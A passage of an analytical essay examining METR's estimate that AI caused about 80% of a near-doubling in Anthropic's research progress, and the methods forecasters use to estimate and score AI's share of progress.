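### How METR narrowed down the causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could have caused it only by starting to grow faster. If training compute had quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have added the same number of points a year in both periods, and so could not explain why the second slope was steeper. METR had the records to check whether compute growth had sped up.

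The same reasoning applies to staff. dprkay (2026), re-plotting METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor while the other considered it one of the two biggest. But if Anthropic was already hiring at this rate in 2024, the earlier slope includes the effect. In models where ideas get harder to find, a company has to keep adding researchers just to maintain its pace. Hiring would explain the acceleration only if it sped up too, or if the new staff were unusually good.

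METR's full analysis also estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithmic progress, according to posts by METR that ETV Bharat reproduces. Even a perfect breakdown would not give AI's share, because people and AI both produce better data and algorithms. To conclude that AI had made algorithms improve faster, METR needed evidence about how the research was done.

METR says the interviews and surveys that formed part of that evidence suggest AI use is doubling the pace of progress in capabilities. But it also says the staff's reports of dramatic gains are hard to interpret, and it gave little weight to the informal polls. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model,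 although researchers described "signs of life".

The 80% figure is METR's guess, not the result of an experiment or a published calculation. METR made it after ruling out one major alternative, finding that people inside the company credited AI with large gains, and examining evidence that it mostly cannot share. This approach is reasonable when there is no direct measurement, but it means the figure could easily have been 60% or 90%.

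### How much of current progress this makes AI responsible for

METR's wording fits the share of the acceleration. If the present rate is s times the earlier one, AI's share of current progress is therefore

0.8(s − 1)/s.

If AI caused 80% of a 2x acceleration at Anthropic, it is responsible for 40% of the company's current progress. The figure is 18% if the acceleration is 1.3x and 53% if it is 3x. Since METR is also unsure of the 80%, the table includes other shares of the acceleration.

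| Acceleration (s) | AI caused 50% of it | AI caused 80% of it | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.9x | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 2x | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 3x | 33% | 53% | 67% |

AI's share of current progress depends at least as much on the size of the acceleration as on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Raising the acceleration from 1.3x to 3x nearly triples that share in every column, while going from AI causing half of the acceleration to causing all of it doubles the share.

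The table treats the two uncertainties as independent, but they may be related. At 2x, an 80% share means that AI added 0.8 times the original rate of progress and other causes added 0.2. Suppose other causes did add 0.2, and METR is unsure only about how much AI added. At 1.3x, AI would then have added 0.1, or a third of the acceleration and 8% of current progress. At 3x, it would have added 1.8, or 90% of the acceleration and 60% of current progress. This range for AI's share of current progress is wider than the table's 18% to 53%.

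An evaluator could also split the acceleration into multiplied factors instead of added points. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes multiply it by about 1.15. AI's share of current progress is then 43%. The difference from 40% is negligible given the other uncertainties.

The counterfactual matters more. The 40% excludes whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025, so it is closest to a counterfactual in which Anthropic's tools had stayed at their earlier level. In that case, the company would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate instead of 2 times. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up factor of about 1.67.

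The 80% estimate is consistent with the interviews, which suggested that AI use was doubling the pace, if AI was already responsible for a fifth of Anthropic's progress in the baseline period. If the old rate is 1 and the present rate is 2, AI would supply 0.2 of the old rate and 0.8 of the increase, for a total of 1. Progress without AI would be half as fast, so the speed-up factor would be exactly 2. Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025, so this is possible, though a fifth would be a large contribution for the tools of that period.

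Because these causes can be complementary, the other 20% of the acceleration is also not necessarily everything that compute, data and staff contributed.

### A larger model or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview scored much better than the models before it. It also belonged to a new family of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Perhaps the company's progress jumped once when it introduced the larger model and then continued at the old pace.

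A one-time jump in scores can look like a steeper trend. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and its scores rise 15 points a year. Six months after the date an evaluator picks as the break in the trend, a larger model adds an extra 5 points. Every later model keeps those points, but the underlying pace is still 15 points a year.

| Months after the break | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
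| Points gained without the step | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| Points gained with the step | 0 | 3.75 | 12.5 | 16.25 | 20 |

The straight line from zero that best fits the bottom row rises by 21 points a year, so the evaluator would report an acceleration of 1.4x. With another year of models and no second step, the same calculation would give about 1.2x, because the step matters less in a longer series. The evaluator could therefore tell a step from a change of slope by waiting for more models, or by looking at models that the company hasn't released.

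METR could look at unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone could support a case for a step at Mythos and no other change, but that the internal models rule this out. Later models can test whether the pace returned to 15 points a year after Mythos, because half a year would then have added 7.5 points, compared with about 14 at nearly twice that pace.

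The argument depends heavily on the unreleased models, partly because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. dprkay notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that each is a different version built on the same pretraining as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. If the inference is right, these two unreleased models add less information than two independently trained models would.

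Ruling out a step on its own does not rule out a step combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways, with these results.

| Way of drawing the trend | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's fit, with no step | Slope 1.9 times the earlier one |
| A step at Mythos and a new slope from then on | Slope 1.63 times the earlier one |
| A step, with the new slope starting ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview | Slope 1.69 times the earlier one |

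The ten weeks allow time for researchers to use Mythos and for its help to show up in later models. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, its share of current progress would be 38%, 31% and 33%, so a step would lower AI's share only modestly. The step's effect could be larger if the 80% guess included the step itself in the acceleration caused by AI.

These re-plots are exploratory, because dprkay chose which models to include after seeing the data, and so few points could support several interpretations. But they show that the acceleration is still more than 1.6x under the most natural alternative to METR's trend.

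METR's finding about training compute leaves open whether there was a step. A company's training compute can grow steadily on average even if the company saves its largest runs for particular models. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the long-run trend for training compute, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it. Mythos would then look like a jump compared with the models just before it, even though compute growth had not changed. METR's statement would still be true, because it is about growth over the whole period.

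The non-Mythos models improve at 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line improves at 27 to 29. These smaller models can't keep gaining on the Mythos models at this rate without soon overtaking them, so one of the slopes has to change. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos outputs. This explanation seems incomplete, since Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

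Distillation of this kind also makes "due to AI" ambiguous, because a teacher model improves its successor without doing any research. Someone studying whether better AI leads to still better AI might count this in AI's share, but someone studying the automation of researchers' work would not.

### When the acceleration began, and what came before

METR compares progress before and after October 2025. If progress sped up gradually, no single date separates an old pace from a new one, and the result depends on which date the evaluator picks. Suppose a company's rate of progress rises steadily from 10 to 30 points a year over two years. If the evaluator splits the two years after six months, the average rate in the second period is 1.8 times the average rate in the first. The ratio is 1.67 if the split comes after a year, and 1.57 if it comes after eighteen months. All three ratios are well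 below the threefold increase in the company's rate from start to finish.

Revenue growth at AI companies has also sped up gradually, with no single event separating slow growth from fast. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, without either company needing to grow faster.

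Placing the break too early can hide a recent acceleration. If Anthropic had kept its old pace for six months after October 2025 and then doubled it, its average pace for the year would be 1.5 times the old one. dprkay's current hypothesis is similar, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and about twice as fast only recently. If so, METR's judgement about October would be right, but only a few months of data would support it.

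Choosing a break because the graph bends there causes the opposite problem. Random scatter always makes some dates look more like turning points than others, so an interval that treats the date as known in advance will be too narrow. METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x across different ways of analysing the data is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than 1.5x to 2.8x, and at 1.1x there is hardly any acceleration to attribute to AI.

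An evaluator can also choose between curves by testing how well each one predicts new data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, including a straight line and a curve that steepens without limit, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. That acceleration came from a new kind of model rather than from AI taking over research. If some of the benefits of reasoning models were still arriving after October 2025, they belong to the 20% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR's estimate does not attribute to AI, and they might make that share larger.

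The pace before October 2025 matters just as much, because the acceleration is the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one. Infobae reports that METR warned Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to normal. Suppose progress was measured at 10 points a year before and 19 after, but the normal pace would have been 13.5. The acceleration relative to normal is then 1.4x, not 1.9x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its share of current progress falls from 38% to 23%.

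METR also gets 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates how much its progress has changed. Or competitors' models may be more tuned to benchmarks than Anthropic's. Their high scores would then exaggerate their abilities, and including them would make the estimate a poor guide to Anthropic's own acceleration. A reader who thinks the two explanations equally likely should probably expect the true figure to be below 1.9x, though 1.4x is not simply a more reliable estimate.

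### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

METR limits its judgement of about 2x to well-specified tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programs that must pass a test. Benchmarks can score these tasks easily. Reinforcement learning also works best on them, because the company can check millions of attempts automatically, and AI research agents can make fast progress on them for the same reason. The index may therefore show improvement where the training methods and the AI research agents are strongest.

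Suppose Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before on easily checked tasks and at the old pace on everything else. If the two kinds of task matter equally, the average pace is 1.45 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be responsible for about a quarter of current progress. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined work, so it can't say how close this case is to the truth.

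A change in how Anthropic divides its training compute could also have made the index rise faster. dprkay believes that reinforcement learning now takes a very high share of that compute, perhaps too high to double again. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could raise scores on checkable tasks faster, even if total compute grew at the same rate. The company's managers decide whether to make such a shift, and the gain from it would end when there was little compute left to move. METR had figures for each kind of training, so it could assess this much better than anyone without them.

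The bias could also go the other way. METR says AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models. A small gain in reliability may add little to a benchmark score but let a customer hand over a whole job instead of half of one. METR also thinks it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, and to further acceleration as AI takes over more research tasks.

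### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

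METR accepts that this leaves the public relying on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Access to the missing material might not settle the question. METR says much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence.

The redactions weaken the three results unequally. Outsiders can examine the AECI graph, and dprkay redrew it with different trend lines. They have far less chance of checking the 80% estimate, because it depends on what caused the speed-up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding that information. He called it commercially sensitive, and he thought that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR.

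His reasoning is plausible, and it shows why the problem may persist. A more specific explanation of AI's contribution is more useful to critics, but also to competitors. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said he believed the company had made the right decision, but that it was still weighing the pros and cons.

At least one redaction concerned a cause other than AI. dprkay quotes a reply in which an Anthropic researcher, whom METR calls L, gave a "[redacted non-AI factor]" as their "favored interpretation". METR knows what the factor is and still arrived at 80%, so it evidently didn't find this explanation sufficient. Readers can't judge whether METR was right, or whether the factor explains a tenth of the acceleration or half.

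Mowshowitz reads the redactions differently, taking METR to imply that AECI is only the part of its case it can make in public and that its private evidence is stronger. METR does say that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions are missing, so he may be right about its confidence in the acceleration. But private evidence could strongly support the claim that progress has doubled without showing as clearly what caused it. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR examine the full report without giving it to competitors.

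Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence. The complaint is largely fair, but METR's verdict still has some value without the evidence, and more than a statement by Anthropic alone would have. METR had not expected a large acceleration, does not take payment from Anthropic, and published several reasons why its verdict could be wrong.

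### How the result compares with Anthropic's own figures

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of the August risk report said that AI had not yet made Anthropic's research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded 2 overall.

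METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both are accurate, but a reader who sees only "less than two" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. ETV Bharat quotes METR's broader criticism that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

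The August statement concerned a world without AI, so the relevant figure is the speed-up factor of about 1.67, not METR's 1.9x. METR's November figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its pace, but also with a factor of 2 or slightly more if AI was already contributing substantially before October 2025.

Anthropic gave further estimates in two of its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. Mowshowitz reports that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. METR explained that its own figure of 1.9x is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

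The estimate rose from at least 1.5x to 1.7x and then 1.9x within about two months. If progress had switched from one constant pace to another in October 2025, adding new models should sometimes raise the estimate and sometimes lower it. A steady rise is more consistent with a trend that was still getting steeper. The evidence is thin because the first figure is only a lower limit and the later estimates share most of their data. Still, it suggests that the date of an estimate and the models it includes matter as much as its exact value.

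OpenAI has released some information on its own research, though it is harder to turn into a share of progress. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI presents as a view from inside the company, appeared in September. One of its graphs shows, by dprkay's reading, that OpenAI's spending on AI use per researcher doubled between 10 July and 15 August. Spending for the researcher at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day. If that figure uses customer prices, OpenAI's real cost might be a tenth of it.

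This figure measures an input. A researcher who uses twice as many tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for AI) may be doing twice as much useful work, or trying more ideas of lower value. The figure would help explain an acceleration at OpenAI if the company's models also began to improve faster soon afterwards. Three more doublings would bring spending to $60,000 a day at customers' prices, or $6,000 at a tenth of those prices, so AI use can't keep growing at this rate for long unless the cost falls.

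McCandlish said on the day METR published its findings that many of its conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he said that AI is making Anthropic's research faster, but that the size of the effect is "hard to say exactly". He did not dispute METR's 80% estimate, but he gave no percentage himself, even though he had access to all the evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

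He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. More benchmark scores would help show whether the trend includes a sudden jump. To test the 80% estimate, outsiders would also need to know how quickly Anthropic's staff and its compute for experiments had grown, when its researchers got each AI tool, and what they did with it.

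## How forecasters handle the question

Forecasters normally find out how accurate they were once the outcome is known. If someone gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, a standard penalty called the *Brier score* is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. Over many days, a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the probabilities she really believes.

The outcome can't settle a forecast of AI's share of progress. Suppose Ana predicts that AI will make a company 1.2 times as fast, Ben predicts 1.5 times, and the company then progresses at 15 points a year. Ana is right if the rate without AI would have been 12.5, and Ben is right if it would have been 10. Nobody observes that rate, so they can't tell who was right.

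An evaluator could estimate the answer and score the forecasts against the estimate. Let the estimate be the true value T plus a consistent bias b and a random error that averages zero. The average squared penalty for a forecast f is then

(f − T − b)² + the variance of the random error.

The random error adds the same amount to everyone's penalty, so it doesn't change who does best on average. The bias shifts the forecast with the lowest penalty to T + b. If the evaluator tends to give AI too much credit, forecasters will do best by giving it too much credit too.

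*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting advanced AI. Most of those forecasts will eventually resolve, but forecasts of AI's share of research progress won't, so forecasters have developed several ways to work around this.

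### Fixing the comparison

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI gradually takes over AI research. The group uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in training compute. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the multiplier at several milestones, reaching 2,000 at the last.

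With a definition like this, people who understand it are at least disagreeing about the same quantity. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the project asked a handful of current and former researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up progress on algorithms. It first summarised the answers as a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2, but the full list ran from just over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2. In its own scenario, the project put the multiplier for December 2024 at 1.05.

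Part of the gap came from the baseline. The survey apparently asked respondents to compare against a world with no AI from after 2022, while the scenario's comparison world also included AI from 2023. The project also suspected that respondents had not fully adjusted for the difference between speeding up researchers and speeding up progress, and other answers suggested that at least two had confused them. The gap between 1.05 and 1.2 matters because the first makes AI responsible for 5% of progress and the second for 17%. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerned much weaker tools.

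Researchers can disagree widely even when they are given a very detailed counterfactual. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five AI researchers to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power kept growing at its usual pace. The researchers first considered a real project that had taken them at least a month, and then the progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

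In the scenario, the company has 900 times as much labour. If progress rises with labour to the power a, an answer of 2 means 900^a = 2, so a is about 0.10. An answer of 20 makes it about 0.44. Everyone considered the same imaginary company but disagreed about how much labour matters when experiments need computing power.

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project had newer evidence from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which fits the simple calculation 2/1.2. They then looked up when the *AI 2027* scenario reaches the same pace, and found that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

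The 1.7 covers all progress, whereas the original multiplier covers only algorithms. In Redwood Research's formula, a third of progress comes from training compute that keeps growing at its old pace, so progress on algorithms has to double in speed for total progress to speed up by a factor of 1.67. A reader who compares the 1.7 directly with the multipliers in the scenario will think AI is contributing less than it is.

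The new estimate greatly changed the group's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. Once it arrives, a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and keep its AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They say this depends on METR being right. If AI had caused only half of the doubling, the 1.7 would be 1.33, so much of the change in these dates depends on a guess, and most of the evidence for that guess is secret.

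### Questions with observable answers

Forecasters also ask *proxy questions*, which have observable answers and stand in for questions that don't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, asks about benchmark scores and the share of American electricity that AI uses, for example. The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question about "weakly general" AI. To count, a single system has to pass several tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. These tests are easy enough to check, but a system could do most of a laboratory's research without being good at the game.

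A forecasting study by METR (2025) considered what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast. Its indicators included unprecedented rises or falls in world energy consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. Energy statistics are public and hard to manipulate, but they would lag behind a speedup in AI progress, and a war or a recession could also change them.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics much closer to the research. The table gives four, with examples of how each could mislead.

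| What to observe | Possible sign that AI is doing more | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | It falls | AI makes each researcher more valuable, so the company hires more |
| How the company divides its computing power | More goes to running AI for its own staff | Staff use AI wastefully because it is free to them |
| Computing power needed for a fixed result | It falls faster than before | People had the ideas |
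| Actions AI may take without human approval | The list grows | The company has become less careful |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because one can make up for another's weaknesses. They suggest that companies could give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials. The forecasts would then be easy to score only for people with access to those figures.

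Scoring forecasts on a proxy question still doesn't test the step from the proxy to AI's share. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have doubled a laboratory's pace by next year. She expects the laboratory to cut its research staff with probability 80% if AI has doubled the pace and 40% if it hasn't. She should therefore give the cut a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. Her probability for the doubling should rise to 0.24/0.52, or 46%, if the cut happens, and fall to 0.06/0.48, or about 13%, if it doesn't. Events can show whether 52% was a good forecast, but not whether the 80% and the 40% were, because nobody will ever know which laboratories' pace AI had really doubled.

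A published index is a convenient proxy, but forecasters still have to choose a curve to extend it. Anthropic's figure for research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On a straight line, it would gain another 25 points in the next six months and reach 51%. But technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow by a constant factor in each period. If the starting share is taken as 1%, the odds grew about 35-fold in those six months, and the same growth again would bring the share to 92%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Later figures can test this forecast, but they will measure AI's share of the work rather than its share of progress.

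Proxies can also be easier than the thing they stand for. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the gap was growing.

A gap of that size would make benchmark trends a very poor guide to AI's contribution. But in spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the gap between METR's test tasks and typical work inside AI companies at a factor of only 2 or 3. Some of the difference between the two estimates may come from the method, since Naam's estimates convert scores on a capability index into task lengths, and some from newer models. In both comparisons, AI still does worse on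 companies' real work than on tests.

### Splitting the estimate into parts

A forecaster can also estimate several smaller quantities and combine them. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that in early April, people at OpenAI and Anthropic did engineering work as if AI made them 1.6 times as fast. He put the speed-up of overall AI progress at only 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is just part of the researchers' work, their work is one of the inputs to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress.

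The uncertainty in each part carries over to the result. Let L be the speed-up of all research labour, a the weight of labour in finding better algorithms, and w the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Then

s = (1 − w) + w × L^a.

Suppose a forecaster considers three values for each part equally likely.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of labour (L) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
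| Weight of labour (a) | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Share from algorithms (w) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The middle values give a speed-up of 1.14. The three low values together give 1.03 and the three high ones 1.41, so AI's share of progress could be from 3% to 29%. But if the parts are independent, each of these extremes has a 1 in 27 chance. Of the 27 combinations, 22 give a speed-up between 1.06 and 1.31. A forecaster who uses the all-low and all-high combinations as the ends of the range will therefore report too wide a range.

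The opposite mistake is to assume independence when the errors are correlated. Someone who overrates AI might choose a high value for L and also believe that labour matters more than chips. If all three parts are always low, middle or high together, the results 1.03, 1.14 and 1.41 each have a one-in-three chance.

Splitting the estimate also shows which measurement would help most. In this example, the lowest and highest possible results differ by 0.37. Learning w would reduce this gap to 0.32, learning a to 0.24, and learning L to 0.15. The forecaster should therefore spend most of her effort on finding out how much AI speeds up labour, even though the other two parts may be easier to look up.

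The range of results doesn't reflect uncertainty about factors the forecaster left out. For example, the formula doesn't account for AI reducing the number of chips that experiments need. If that turned out to be AI's main contribution, all 27 results could be too low.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed *reciprocal scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. If she believes the other forecasters are trying to be accurate, her best strategy is to try to be accurate too.

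Karger and his colleagues first tested this on questions that had answers. People rewarded in this way were about as accurate as those rewarded with an ordinary scoring rule. They then had forecasters estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, a question that also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Two groups could estimate AI's share of progress in the same way. They would need the same definition and preferably the same evidence, so that each could expect the other to reason about the same thing.

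The method rewards agreement, even on a false answer. Suppose the true share is 50% and one forecaster has private evidence for it, but she knows that everyone in the other group has read a news story giving 80%. With a squared penalty, she loses 30² = 900 points if she answers honestly and none if she repeats the news story's figure. If she repeats it, her evidence never reaches the people who asked for the estimate. Since METR published its 80%, any panel on this question would probably have the same problem.

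A forecast also depends on whose answers the forecaster is trying to match. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict other groups' answers as well as give their own. The median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among "superforecasters", who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 3% among experts on AI. Someone trying to match the experts should therefore give a number almost eight times as high as someone trying to match the superforecasters.

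Agreement between two estimates in the published debate needs the same caution. Cotra calculates that researchers at Anthropic must be working about 10 times as fast, and finds this surprisingly close to the staff's own figure of about 12. But, as described earlier, staff could honestly answer 12 when their work is only about 5 times as valuable. The two numbers would then measure different things and be close only by coincidence.

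### How the forecasts for 2026 fared

Several experienced forecasters underestimated AI in 2026, and their clearest errors were about things that could be measured. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year. About a month later, Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) called her predictions about software engineering "much too conservative". Those predictions were about the length of the tasks that models could complete in METR's tests, so a few new measurements were enough to show the error.

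Greenblatt had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but by spring he expected it to be a decent amount faster. He had also raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt had underestimated AI's ability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had thought AI could handle such tasks when they were about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests, but the real factor seemed to be about 20.

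Greenblatt's forecast of AI's effect on the pace of research is harder to judge. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is consistent with his published estimate of 1.15 or 1.2 for early April, though that estimate covered only the pace at the time. METR's November result looks much higher, at about 2.

The 1.3 and the 2 aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2 includes acceleration that AI did not cause. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is 2/1.2, or about 1.67. METR also said that an acceleration of only 1.3 would not surprise it. With the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would then be 1.3/1.06, or about 1.23, which is inside Greenblatt's range. If AI caused only half of a doubling, the speed-up is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, just outside that range.

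METR's judgement and Greenblatt's forecast are mismatched in other ways too. METR's judgement describes October, when AI's contribution was probably larger than earlier in the year. If the speed-up had risen steadily from 1.15 in April to 1.67 in October, it would have averaged 1.41 over those months. METR also studied only Anthropic, where Greenblatt expected a larger speed-up than at OpenAI and a much larger one than at Google DeepMind. Greenblatt's figures cover everything AI contributes, while the 1.67 leaves out what AI was already adding before October 2025, which makes his forecast look better than it should.

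METR's figure is also an estimate, with the weaknesses already described. When a forecast doesn't match such an estimate, either the forecaster or the evaluator might be wrong. Greenblatt's range was probably too low, since METR's central figures are well above it and his other expectations for the year erred in the same direction. But no scoring rule could assign him a definite penalty.

### When a yes or no is enough

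A company doesn't need to know AI's exact share to decide whether to take precautions. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires only that the pace of progress double and that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its IPO filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She argues, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic has already met it.

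Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument is strongest on the question of attribution. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 50% of the acceleration, the pace without AI would be 1.5 times the old one. It would be 1.2 times the old one if AI caused 80%, and the same as the old one if AI caused all of it. In each case the pace would not have doubled without AI, so the disagreement between 50% and 80% does not affect her argument, though it makes a large difference to AI's share of progress.

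This wouldn't hold for every acceleration. If progress had tripled and AI had caused less than half of the increase, other causes would have more than doubled the pace by themselves.

The word "plausibly" lowers the standard of proof further, with good reason. Suppose taking precautions means a loss of 1 unit, and going without them means a loss of 10 if AI has doubled the pace. The precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of a doubling is above 10%. Two experts who put that chance at 40% and 70% can agree on what to do. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of them put the chance below 10%.

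The size of the acceleration is harder to judge, because METR's estimates are close to the threshold of a doubled growth rate. If we treat METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's benchmark scores as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the rate has more than doubled is about 40%. An estimate that the rate had quadrupled would have settled the question even with a wide range around it, because it would have been so far from the threshold.

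METR may also have used an unusually slow period as its baseline. The policy's threshold is twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's baseline rate, Anthropic could have doubled the baseline rate without reaching the policy's threshold. This seems to be the best argument against Cotra's reading, but outsiders can't check it without older data.

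But the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion. Still, a company at 1.9 whose pace is rising has good reason to expect 2, so Cotra's reading doesn't require the doubling to have happened already.

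Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set similar triggers for reconsidering their plans. One of their examples is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, which evaluators could test. Another is AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. This second trigger is less concrete because it is a share of work, and the date on which AI crosses it would depend on how someone lists and weights the tasks.

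### One number or a range

People who dislike false precision often prefer to say "a large part" or "a majority". There is good evidence that such vagueness has a cost. If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster states q, her average Brier penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part of the penalty is unavoidable, and the second comes from stating the wrong number. Rounding a well-judged 65% to 50% raises the average penalty from 0.2275 to 0.25, or by about 10%.

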